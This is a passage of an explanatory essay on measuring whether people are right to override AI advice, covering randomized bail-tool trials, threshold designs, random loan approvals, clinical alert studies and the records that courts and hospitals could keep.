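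In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors, either in the whole sample or separately among men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

The researchers call these estimates relatively precise, but they could still have failed to detect a useful effect. About 25% of the defendants were arrested for a new crime. If that rate held among those released, the standard error for total errors would be about 3.6 percentage points before adjusting for recorded facts. The tool could therefore have prevented or caused as many as seven errors per 100 cases without the trial clearly showing it.

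Griffin and colleagues later reported on the full trial, which assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed defendants for two years. The advice again changed decisions modestly. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, officials gave signature bonds to 58% without the tool and 45% with it. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of defendants committed new crimes when officials had the tool and 27% when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't clearly change either.

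### Fewer errors or fewer crimes?

Crime rates could have stayed flat even if the decisions improved. Griffin and colleagues estimate that cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, while the rest would offend or not regardless of the official's decision. If that is right, even perfect advice could barely have changed the crime rate, though it could have spared many people needless bail.

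The same estimate shows why it matters that the error count ignores Y(1). In the example of 1,000 cases, the advice reduced false negatives by 8. If bail doesn't affect behaviour, those 8 offenders only moved from the "released" row to the "cash bail" row, and the ones who could pay went home and offended anyway. The error count then falls by 8 although no crime was prevented. The 28 people whom the judge spared needless bail are better off whether or not bail affects behaviour.

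Griffin and colleagues also suggest that the tool was poor at sorting people by risk. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. But officials' decisions partly determined who was in this comparison. If they released high-scoring people only when something in court suggested they were safe, the score would look weaker than it was. This problem is limited because many people with cash bail also got out. Griffin and colleagues describe both explanations as their best guess.

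A hospital can often make a simpler comparison. It could hide an AI's advice about blood thinners for randomly chosen patients, then compare how often patients in each group had strokes, which the drugs help prevent, and serious bleeds, which they can cause. Both harms are visible whether or not the doctor prescribes the drug, so the hospital would learn whether showing the advice helped patients without having to estimate Y(0). But it would not learn which overrides were right. Doctors might do better overall because they accepted good advice more often, even if they still rejected some advice they should have followed.

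Dane County expanded its use of the PSA four years before it heard the final results of the randomized trial. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a December 2019 memo by Clark-Bernhardt, announced that officials would receive the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. Once randomization ended, there were no new cases without the PSA to compare with the rest.

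Randomizing matters because a court's other practices can change during a study. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* mentions that the county changed the timing of first hearings early in the study. While cases were being randomized, a change like this affected both groups alike. A comparison of cases before and after the county adopted the tool would have mixed the tool's effect with the effect of the new timing.

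### Could the tool have decided alone?

The tool did not decide cases for any group in the trial. But the researchers know what it would have recommended in every case, so they can work out part of what would have happened if it had decided.

As in the earlier examples, only the disagreements matter, and there were 284 in the 943 cases with hidden advice. The judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and we know the number who offended, *f*. The judge gave cash bail to 89 people whom the tool would have released, and we don't know the number who would have offended, *u*.

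If the tool had decided, there would have been u − f more false negatives, and (195 − f) − (89 − u) more false positives. The second expression simplifies to 106 + u − f. For any value of ℓ, the tool's loss minus the judge's is therefore

(1 + ℓ)(u − f) + 106ℓ.

The bounds come from trying the lowest and highest possible values of u.

The tool has more false positives than the judge unless f is at least 106, which would mean that more than half of the 195 people offended. That would be surprising, since a quarter of all defendants in the sample did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that relying on the tool alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail, both overall and for men and non-white defendants. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. Total errors were significantly higher under the tool for non-white defendants.

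Much of this result follows from how often the tool recommends cash bail. It recommended cash bail for 344 of the 943 defendants, while the judge imposed it on 238. A rule that imposes cash bail on 106 more people will usually impose it needlessly on more people, even if it ranks them well by risk.

Randomization narrows the bounds because the researchers can combine evidence from both groups. Suppose the tool would release 640 people in each group of 1,000. Without the advice, the judge releases 540 of them, of whom 100 offend. With the advice, the judge releases 570, of whom 474 do not offend. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so between 100 and 640 − 474 = 166 of the 640 would offend if all were released. Without the advice, the judge set bail for the other 100 people. At most 166 − 100 = 66 of them would have offended if released, so u is between 0 and 66 instead of between 0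 and 100.

### How bad must needless bail be?

Whether to prefer the judge or the tool depends on ℓ, which is how bad needless cash bail is relative to releasing someone who commits a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge deciding without advice is preferable when ℓ is at least 1.78. Below that, the evidence is inconclusive. For white defendants and for women, it is inconclusive at every value they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

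A value of 1.78 implies that cash bail is worthwhile only for people with more than a 64% risk of offending (1.78/2.78), so someone who held that value would probably impose it on very few of these defendants. At a value of 0.25, which implies a cut-off of 20%, the trial can't show whether the judge or the tool does better.

The turning point varies with the outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues put it at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Only 5% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so most of the cash bail that the tool recommended would have been unnecessary if judged by violent crime alone.

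The tool alone was never clearly preferable, but the bounds make it very hard to show that it was. With ℓ = 1 and only the cases in which the advice was hidden, the tool certainly makes more errors than the judge if fewer than 53 of the 195 people released against its recommendation offended. It certainly makes fewer only if more than 142 did. Between those figures, the answer depends on the 89 people whose behaviour we can't see. The method is much more likely to show that a harsh tool is worse than the judge than that it is better.

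Researchers can use the same data to test rules that nobody used in the trial, as long as they can compute what each rule would have recommended. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, by giving it the facts that the PSA uses and having it choose between release and cash bail. Its choices would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's, overall and in every subgroup. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

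This tells us little about how well a language model can judge risk. The prompt told Llama 3 to impose bail if the risks were "too high" without saying how high that was, so the model had to set its own threshold, and it set a harsh one. Newer models are also far more capable. Anyone with the data could repeat the test on a newer model, with a stated value of ℓ, without running another trial.

### Did the advice improve the overrides?

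When the tool recommended cash bail, judges released 57% of defendants if they hadn't seen the recommendation and 48% if they had. Seeing the recommendation therefore led judges to override it less often. Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether the overrides that judges dropped would have been mistakes.

Suppose there are 100 such defendants in each group. Without the advice, the judge releases 57, of whom 17 offend and 40 don't. With it, the judge releases 48, of whom 12 offend and 36 don't. The advice removes five false negatives and adds four false positives, a net improvement of one if ℓ = 1.

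The researchers found no significant improvement of this kind. They also found none in a similar comparison of defendants whom the tool advised releasing. Judges imposed cash bail on 15% of these defendants without the advice and 11% with it. The outcomes of those given bail are missing, but the same cancellation works here because the coin also makes the defendants with and without the advice alike on average.

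Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge does not necessarily override the tool correctly. Their comparison shows only that seeing the advice did not clearly improve judges' choices about when to depart from it. The remaining overrides could still have been better than following the tool. In the example, following the tool in all 100 cases would have prevented the 12 false negatives but added 36 false positives, so the 48 overrides reduced the loss if ℓ was above one-third, whatever effect the advice had on them.

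A court might also want to show the recommendation only where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best simple rule based on the tool's three scores. The rule they found shows judges the recommendation only when the scores for missing court and for a new crime are both fairly high and the tool also flags a risk of violence. They estimated that this would lead to about one fewer error per 100 cases than never showing the recommendation. A similar rule for when judges should follow the tool's recommendation would prevent about 0.4 errors per 100 cases in the worst case. The researchers used the same cases to find the rules and to estimate the gains, so even these small gains may be overestimated.

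### Why did judges do worse elsewhere?

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic court described in the last section did worse than the algorithm. In Dane County, the algorithm looked worse than the judge. Both results could be right, which is easiest to see by imagining them in one court.

Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would offend if released. The judge releases 750. The AI ranks defendants by risk slightly better than the judge does, but the county has set the AI's threshold so that it recommends releasing only 640.

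| Who decides | Released | Released and offend | Needless bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 750 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| AI at the county's threshold | 640 | 112 | 222 | 334 |
| AI releasing as many as the judge | 750 | 140 | 140 | 280 |

Angelova and colleagues compare judges with the AI at equal release rates. By that measure the judge does worse, because 20% of the people the judge releases offend, compared with 18.7% of those the AI would release. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge with the recommendations the tool actually made. By that measure the judge does better, with 300 errors to the AI's 334. The AI predicts better than the judge, but the threshold the county set for it leads to recommendations with more errors than the judge's decisions.

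The real thresholds differed in much the same way. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants in Dane County, where judges imposed it on about 25%. In the mid-Atlantic court, the algorithm advised releasing about 84% of defendants and judges released about 83%. To test how much this difference matters, researchers could move the PSA's threshold until it recommended bail as often as the Dane County judges imposed it, then recalculate the bounds. The match would be approximate because the PSA's scores are coarse.

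The threshold may not be the whole explanation. The tools probably also differed in quality, and a judge needs less skill to beat a weak one. The mid-Atlantic algorithm clearly sorted defendants by risk, while the PSA seems to have sorted them poorly in Dane County, as Griffin and colleagues suggest.

The judges may also have had different information. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report, with little input from lawyers. At the Dane County hearing that PBS Wisconsin describes, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, the public defender argued for a second chance, and the official called it a close call. Such arguments could provide useful private information, although the trial doesn't show that they did. The Dane County officials might also resemble the one judge in ten who beat the algorithm elsewhere.

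The two studies also measure different things. Angelova and colleagues count missed court dates and new arrests together, while the main Dane County results count only new crimes. A defendant who pays cash bail counts as released in the mid-Atlantic data, but in the Dane County data counts as having received the harsher decision, even if they paid the same day.

The estimate of 90% relies on extrapolating a line to defendants whom judges jailed. The Dane County bounds don't need that line, but they don't settle the comparison for anyone who puts ℓ below 1.78. Neither result answers the general question of whether judges should be able to override an algorithm.

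### When only the recommendation changes

The Dane County trial randomly gave judges either both the risk scores and the recommendation or neither, so it can't show which of them influenced the judges. Kentucky's 2011 law, which added a recommendation to an existing risk score, came closer to separating their effects.

Albright used about 131,000 cases to estimate the effect of the advice. The Kentucky tool gave each defendant up to 24 points, and the recommendation of no money bail applied to those with fewer than 14. After the law, people who scored just below 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those who scored 14 or just above. But the gap was 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because the tool labelled the lower-scoring group "moderate" and the other "high". Subtracting the earlier gap leaves about 6.2 percentage points. Since 16% of people with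 a score of 14 avoided money bail, this is a rise of roughly 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges learning the risk level for the first time. Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results suggest that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives the 30–40% rise that Albright attributes to the recommendation itself.

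A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge would hardly need a tool to see that they were low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the law took effect.

Kentucky's judges could still override the advice by giving a court officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Many abandoned their previous practice even though the tool gave them no new information about the defendant. This fits Albright's view that they wanted protection from blame.

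The legislature had also set its threshold far from the judges' own practice. About 90% of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation. Albright calculates that the threshold would have had to be 4 points instead of 14 to match what judges were already doing.

This changes how we should interpret the fall in disagreement in Dane County, from 30% of cases to 24%. The judges may have learned from the tool and corrected their predictions, or they may have kept their predictions and decided that disagreeing was no longer worth the risk of blame. A court that counted only overrides couldn't tell which had happened, and might conclude that judges had become more confident in the tool when they were only being cautious.

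## What else could be randomized, and at what cost?

A trial that randomly shows or hides the AI's advice can't reveal whether a court's judges are right to reject advice they have seen, because it never reverses those decisions. To find out, the court has to randomize what the AI advises or what happens after a judge disagrees with the AI.

### Bringing in another person

The mildest option is to assign cases to decision-makers at random, much as a rota did in the court that Angelova and colleagues studied. Every case still gets a qualified decision-maker, so nobody faces a new kind of risk. But comparing decision-makers reveals nothing about overrides that all of them would make.

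Randomly choosing whether to follow the human or the AI each time they disagree would reveal much more. A court could hardly decide at random whether to jail someone, but it could randomly choose whether the human or the AI makes that decision.

Suppose the judges in a large court want to jail 2,000 defendants whom the AI advised releasing. The court picks half of these cases at random and sends them to a second judge, whose decision is final. The second judge releases 400 of the 1,000 defendants, and 60 of them (15%) offend. If the court thinks jail is justified only above a 20% risk, jailing those 400 would have been a mistake on average. The trial tests only the overrides that the second judge reverses, because the other 600 defendants stay in jail and no one can observe how they would have behaved if released. Those 600 are probably riskier, since the second judge chose to keep them there.

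People in jail can't offend, so this court could have learned the same thing by sending all 2,000 cases for review. A hospital would need to send a random half, because patients can do well or badly under either decision. It should compare all the patients whose cases went to a second doctor with all those whose cases didn't. If it looked only at the reversed decisions, it would confuse the effect of the reversal with the second doctor's reasons for it. The second doctor also shouldn't know which opinion came from the AI, since some reviewers would side with a colleague out of loyalty.

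Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a binding second review, but it isn't randomly assigned. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a tool that scores reports of child neglect from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. The rule covers every such override, so there are no unreviewed ones for comparison.

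A technical fault in Allegheny accidentally created an experiment by showing screeners some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval, so they could partly detect the tool's errors. But a score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have shown, so the result doesn't show whether the overrides protected children.

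*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, is relevant to other counties considering Allegheny's default. It estimated what would happen if high scores automatically led to an investigation, and found no significant expected benefit over letting workers see the score and decide for themselves.

### Moving the threshold

A court can also randomize the threshold at which the AI recommends intervention. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) describes a *tie-breaker design*, which uses two cut-offs. For example, the AI might always recommend jail above a 50% risk, never below 30%, and by coin flip in between. The court would learn how the advice affects decisions and outcomes for defendants in the middle band. Only those defendants, and the people they might harm, bear any risk from the experiment.

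A wider band gives more information. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) models the outcome as one straight line for people who receive an intervention and another for those who don't. Suppose the scores are evenly spread, the original threshold is in the middle, and Δ is the share of cases in the random band. Under this model, each case is worth

4 − 3(1 − Δ²)²

times as much as a case under a fixed threshold. Randomizing everyone gives 4, the figure that *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) reports. Randomizing the middle half gives about 2.3, and the middle fifth only about 1.2. The cost is that some higher-risk people miss an intervention that lower-risk people receive, which matters most if the higher-risk people would have benefited more.

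Few, if any, published trials seem to have randomized the alert threshold of a working AI system. The alternative is to extrapolate from a trial of one threshold to another. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) tries this in a simulated trial based on court data. The trial's threshold produced alerts for 28.1% of people, while the proposed threshold would produce them for 80.2%. About half of the people would therefore get an alert even though nobody like them got one in the trial, so the paper can only bound the effect.

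Randomizing the threshold case by case is also a problem because people's response to advice may depend on how often they get it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges who respond less when an algorithm recommends detention too often. In that simulation, the measured effect of the advice on judges' decisions changes with the threshold, but the effect on how many decisions are correct barely changes. A court could avoid mixing thresholds by assigning one to each judge, but it would then compare a few dozen judges instead of thousands of cases.

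In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) randomized the whole recommendation rule in this way, though only in an online game. Each of 1,083 participants made 25 decisions about hiring imaginary applicants. They knew which job the applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type.

Without advice, participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time. With the advice that would have been most accurate if everyone had followed it, they were right 76.2% of the time and rejected 19.7% of the advice. Another algorithm was designed to give the best advice on applicants who weren't engineers, without regard to engineers, all of whom were good hires. Participants knew which applicants were engineers and could override advice against hiring them. They rejected more of this algorithm's advice, 25.6%,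 but were right 81.6% of the time.

A high override rate can therefore be a sign of a well-designed tool. But the participants had a chart showing how job and personality determined who was a good hire, and judges and doctors have nothing equivalent.

### Either side of a fixed threshold

An organisation that won't randomize anything can compare cases just above and just below its existing threshold. Patients who score 64 and 66 should be very similar, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 suggests the alert made a difference. This is called a *regression discontinuity design*, and it exposes nobody to extra risk.

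*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients just above and just below an alert threshold at Stanford Hospital. Software scored each patient every 15 minutes and, when the score reached 65, alerted the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. The main analysis covered roughly 950 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

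The evidence for a benefit is fairly weak. The interval includes zero when the researchers add patients more than 9 points from the threshold, and deaths did not clearly change. Staff decide whether to call an emergency team, so the bedside meetings may have replaced some of these calls without making patients healthier.

The alert may also have changed the scores used to sort the patients. Suppose a patient scores 65, the alert brings help, and the next score is 60 instead of 75. That patient's highest score is 65, which puts them in the group just above the threshold. A similar patient who first scores 64 gets no help and rises to 75, so they are no longer in the group just below the threshold. The group just above therefore includes patients who were about to get much worse, while the group just below has lost them, so the alert looks less useful than it was.

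Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, works out how large this error can be. In one constructed example, an alert that reduces risk by 4 percentage points appears to increase it by 1. If alerts only lower later scores, they add patients to the group just above the threshold. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error can't exceed the share of that group that the alerts added. If alerts added 5% of the group, the estimate is wrong by at most 5 percentage points.

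But alerts might lower some patients' scores and raise others', for example by prompting closer monitoring that picks up more bad readings. The estimate could then be wrong even if the two groups are the expected size. Gallo and colleagues acknowledged the general problem and found no unusual bunching of scores at the threshold. A hospital that keeps every score can largely avoid the problem by comparing patients on their first score, as long as early and late alerts work equally well.

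Other things may change at the threshold. Albright had to allow for this in Kentucky, where the risk label changed at the same score as the recommendation. Liu and colleagues also point out that the result applies only to people right at the threshold. A doctor therefore can't use the Stanford study to decide whether to ignore an alert for a patient who scores 90.

Changing the referral threshold over time gives effect estimates at more than one risk score. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) simulates a clinic that refers its first 400 patients if their risk is above 10%. The clinic then resets the threshold after every 100 patients to refer about 30% of patients. At the last threshold, the method estimated an effect of 0.240, close to the true value of 0.247.

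### Saying yes to some refused cases

Lenders can observe the missing outcomes by approving some loans at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,967 micro-loans in Spain that the lender Monedo approved this way. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of them, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved as usual. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), which uses the same data, explains that the lender granted the random loans without scoring the applicants. The loans therefore went to people it would have accepted as well as people it would have refused.

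The 66% default rate is hard to reconcile with Monedo's other figures. The company normally accepted about 69% of applicants. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the default rate for all applicants would have been 0.69 × 39% + 31%, or about 58%. The random loans must have gone to a riskier mix of people, perhaps in a different period, so we can't attribute the whole 27-point gap to Monedo's screening.

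The random loans still allow a rare check on methods for handling missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues used the ordinary loan records to estimate how well a credit score would rank the applicants given random loans by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reweighting the records gave a typical error of 0.128, no better than the 0.123 from ignoring refused applicants. A method that added prior estimates of the refused applicants' risk had an error of 0.011.

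To test its loan officers' overrides, a lender would approve a random share of the applicants the AI would accept but an officer refused. The lender would lose money on any defaults, and the borrowers' credit records would suffer. At Monedo's rates, the randomly approved loans produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary loans would have.

A hospital could also randomize follow-up tests. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 scans as showing a tumour and a radiologist judges them all to be clear. The hospital promptly gives a random 100 of these patients a second scan and finds 4 tumours. It can then estimate that the radiologist missed about 40 tumours across the 1,000 scans, though the true number could be from about 11 to 99. The patients who have the second scan risk a false alarm and a needless biopsy, but some gain an earlier diagnosis.

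### Whom does encouragement tell us about?

Researchers often can't force people to accept a treatment, but they can randomize who is encouraged to accept it. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, calls this an *encouragement design* and gives the example of reminding people to renew their food benefits. AI advice can also be an encouragement, because it changes some decisions without forcing any.

Suppose an AI recommends a drug for 2,000 patients, and a hospital shows its advice to doctors for a random half.

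| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Received the drug | 450 | 600 |
| Had a stroke | 62 | 50 |

The advice led to 150 more prescriptions and 12 fewer strokes. If it affected patients only through the prescription, the drug prevented 12 strokes among those 150 patients, or 8 per 100. The general formula is

effect where advice changed the decision = change in outcome rate / change in decision rate.

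The 8 per 100 applies only to patients whose doctors prescribed the drug because of the advice. Economists call these cases *compliers*. Doctors overrode the advice for another 400 patients, and the trial can't show whether the drug would have helped them. An encouragement design can show whether a disagreement was a mistake only if the encouragement leads the person to give it up.

The calculation also assumes that advice never makes a doctor do the opposite of what it recommends, such as withholding the drug just because a computer suggested it. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the calculation also fails if advice changes how people carry out a decision, such as how much effort they make. The Stanford alert led to a meeting about the patient's whole care, so researchers couldn't use it to measure the effect of any one treatment.

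An AI normally gives the same advice for the same facts, so its advice isn't randomized. Zhou adapts the method to this situation by assuming that the human has no useful private information, an assumption also used in reweighting.

Stronger encouragement to follow the AI would affect more of the overrides. A hospital could require doctors to write down a reason for a random half of their overrides, or to phone a senior colleague first. Comparing the two halves would show how patients were affected when doctors dropped an override because of the extra trouble. Doctors would probably drop the overrides they felt least sure about, so testing the ones they kept would still require someone with the power to reverse them.

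### When is it fair to leave a decision to chance?

A random choice is easier to justify when nobody knows which option is better. A disagreement between a doctor and an AI suggests some uncertainty, but the doctor may have no doubt. If the doctor knows that the patient is allergic to the recommended drug, no trial should randomize that decision. Doctors could exempt such cases by recording a reason before the random draw. But the exempt cases would include many of the best overrides, so the trial would make overrides in general look worse than they are.

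A patient can recover from an unnecessary scan and a lender from a bad micro-loan, but a month in jail or a death after doctors withdraw life support can't be undone. A trial can limit the harm by using chance only to move people to the milder option. At bail, that means releasing more people, which shifts the risk from defendants to the public.

Patients can consent to take part in a trial. Defendants can too, though someone who faces jail will probably agree to anything that offers a chance of release. The people a released defendant might harm can't consent, because nobody knows who they are. Loan applicants may not realise that the lender would normally have refused them, so the lender should tell them.

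The law rules out randomizing some decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues explain that Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges child abuse as the state defines it. Where the law requires a judge to decide each case on its merits, a coin toss between jail and release would be very hard to defend. Randomly assigning the case to one of two judges is easier to defend, because either judge would still decide it on its merits, and many courts already assign cases by rota.

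Comparisons at a fixed threshold raise few of these problems. Stanford's review board exempted Gallo and colleagues' study from ethical review and did not require patients' consent.

### How many disagreements would a trial need?

Suppose 30% of cases turn out badly when people override the AI, and 25% would if they followed its advice. The number of disagreements needed in each arm of a trial is roughly

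n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05².

This comes to about 1,250 disagreements in each group, or 2,500 in all. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If people override 16% of the AI's recommendations, it takes about 15,600 decisions to produce 2,500 disagreements.

This assumes that randomization determines the final decision in every disagreement. If a second reviewer reverses only 40% of the overrides, a 5-point benefit in those cases becomes a 2-point difference between the arms, and the trial has to be much larger to detect it.

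| Share of overrides that the trial reverses | Disagreements per arm | Total decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,250 | 15,600 |
| 40% | 8,100 | 101,000 |
| 15% | 58,000 | 727,000 |

The mid-Atlantic bail court had about 160 overrides a month. At that rate, a trial that reversed every override in one arm would take about 15 months. A trial in which a second reviewer reversed 40% of them would take more than eight years.

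## What should be recorded when a person disagrees with an AI?

A trial of overrides may take years to gather enough cases, but a court or hospital can start keeping useful records now. It should keep them for every case in which the AI gives advice, including those where the person follows it, because most methods compare these cases with overrides. The items below are the ones needed to apply the methods. The law may also require some of them, as the next section explains.

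### The advice

The record should include the recommendation exactly as the person saw it. An auditor can't count overrides without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at one hospital system, a little over half of them taken after the system introduced an AI. When the AI found a clot, radiologists saw an orange alert and a picture of the suspicious area. Otherwise they saw a grey mark. They rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. The display also improved over the study period, so clearer alerts could explain some of the fall. Saved images of the screen would help researchers check whether they did.

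Angelova and colleagues needed the risk score to work out whom the algorithm would release if it matched each judge's release rate. Comparing cases just above and below a threshold requires both the score and the threshold. The lung-scan data record only whether the AI flagged a clot, so we can't tell whether radiologists mostly rejected borderline findings or also rejected ones it scored as nearly certain.

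An analyst reweighting past decisions needs the model version and its inputs to know what the AI would have recommended in each case, since an updated model may give different advice. Alur and colleagues' test for private information also needs the inputs, because it pairs cases with matching inputs. The hospital should save the inputs as they were when the AI gave its advice. If a later blood test overwrites an earlier one, the file will seem to show that the AI had information it never received.

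The AI should also compute and store recommendations for cases where the person decides without seeing them. Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare the Dane County judges with the tool only because they knew what the tool would have recommended in cases the judges decided without it.

### The decision

Comparing judges or doctors requires a permanent ID for each of them and a note of how each case reached them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had to match radiologists by name across several databases, partly with a language model, and reduced 889 combinations of name and identifier to 843 people. A wrong match would mix two radiologists' records. They also collected 60 facts about each case to test whether patients were assigned to radiologists more or less at random. A note such as "next on the rota" or "sent to a specialist because the scan was difficult" would show this more directly.

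If software randomly decides who sees the advice, or which overrides go to a second reviewer, analysts need a record of the probability it used. If a hospital shows advice in 80% of emergencies but only 20% of routine cases, the advice will look harmful unless analysts can use those probabilities to reweight the cases.

"Accepted" and "rejected" are too coarse to describe the final action. A doctor may prescribe the recommended drug at half the dose, or cancel an order and place it again the next day, as many doctors did in the Seoul emergency department. If the log links a patient's outcome to the wrong decision, reweighting gives the wrong answer, and so does any estimate of a drug's effect from a trial that randomizes the advice.

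Timestamps show whether the person could have used the advice. The typical radiologist in the lung-scan study received 99.7% of alerts after opening the scan, and moved the cursor over the AI's picture in only 32% of alerts. An apparent override may therefore come from someone who never looked at the picture, and it would be a mistake to count it as a rejection of the advice.

Radiologists who rarely looked at the picture (8% of alerts) and those who often did (45%) both agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time. Radiologists in between agreed 91% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked were bypassing the AI, while those who often looked were checking it carefully. An auditor who had only the final decisions couldn't tell these two groups apart.

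### The outcome

Every comparison of outcomes depends on following people up on the same schedule, whatever the decision was. Of 35,896 patients who had a first lung scan with the AI, only 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days, presumably because their doctors had a reason to order it. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found, both the radiologists and the AI found no clot on 54% of the second scans. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have dissolved, since patients diagnosed with one usually get blood thinners.

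A court should record a jailed defendant's outcome as missing, because an entry of "no misconduct" would make the AI look safer than it is.

### The provisional decision

An auditor also needs a record of the person's provisional decision, made before seeing the advice. Without it, we can't tell whether the advice changed the person's mind. Radiologists in the lung-scan study may have rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time because they learned from it, or because they became more willing to defer to it. If they had recorded their first readings, we could distinguish learning, which would move those readings closer to the AI's, from deference, which would lead to more changes after the alert.

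The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Since the clinicians could see the list, we don't know how often they would have reached the same diagnosis without it.

A final decision can also hide how much someone disagreed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, participants gave about equal weight to their own first estimate and the AI's when making their final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells and the AI says 60%, the final answer will probably be near 40%. A log of final answers would show a gap of 20 points from the AI's estimate, half the initial disagreement.

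Recording people's answers before they see the AI's also shows when its advice does harm. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. The researchers could count these changes only because they had both the first and final answers.

### Combining the person's judgment with the AI's

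A person's provisional decision can reflect information that isn't on file. In *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) prove that the best rule using both the patient's file and the doctor's intended choice does at least as well as both the doctor and the best rule using the file alone.

Suppose a randomized trial has shown how two kinds of patient fare with and without a drug, and hospital records show how they fare when doctors decide without advice. The table gives the number of bad outcomes per 1,000 patients.

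| Patients | Everyone gets the drug | Nobody gets it | Doctors decide | Opposite of doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 250 | 220 | 230 |
| Complicated | 300 | 280 | 240 | 340 |

We can know the results of the policy in the last column without trying it. Each patient gets the drug either when doctors decide or when we reverse their decisions, but not both, so those two columns must add up to the same total as the first two.

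The best rule based on the file gives the drug to every ordinary patient and no complicated ones, which leads to 200 + 280 = 480 bad outcomes. When doctors decide alone, there are 460. Giving the drug to every ordinary patient but letting doctors decide in complicated cases reduces the total to 440.

The same figures show which disagreements were right on average. For complicated patients, the file-based rule advises against the drug. Doctors depart from that advice only by giving the drug to some of these patients, so the 40 fewer bad outcomes under the doctors' decisions come from treating them. For ordinary patients, the rule advises the drug, and doctors withhold it from some of them, which leads to 20 more bad outcomes.

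If x is the information in the file and p is the provisional decision, the rule is to choose the decision d with the lowest average Y(d) among cases with the same x and p. For each kind of patient, this gives one of three instructions: follow the file-based advice, follow your provisional decision, or do the opposite of it.

Doing the opposite of what doctors choose makes sense only if their choices lead to worse results than both treating everyone and treating nobody. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century physician who noticed more deaths from fever among women who had gone to elite maternity wards because complications were expected. Doctors there came from autopsies without washing their hands.

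When doctors have private information, patients' records alone can't show how patients would fare under each treatment. Stensrud and colleagues suggest randomly assigning patients to treatment, no treatment or the doctor's choice. If a hospital recorded the doctor's provisional decision in all three groups, it could directly compare patients for whom doctors had made the same decision. If using these decisions didn't improve the rule for choosing treatment, the doctors probably had no useful private information. If it did, the hospital could try to find out what was missing from the records.

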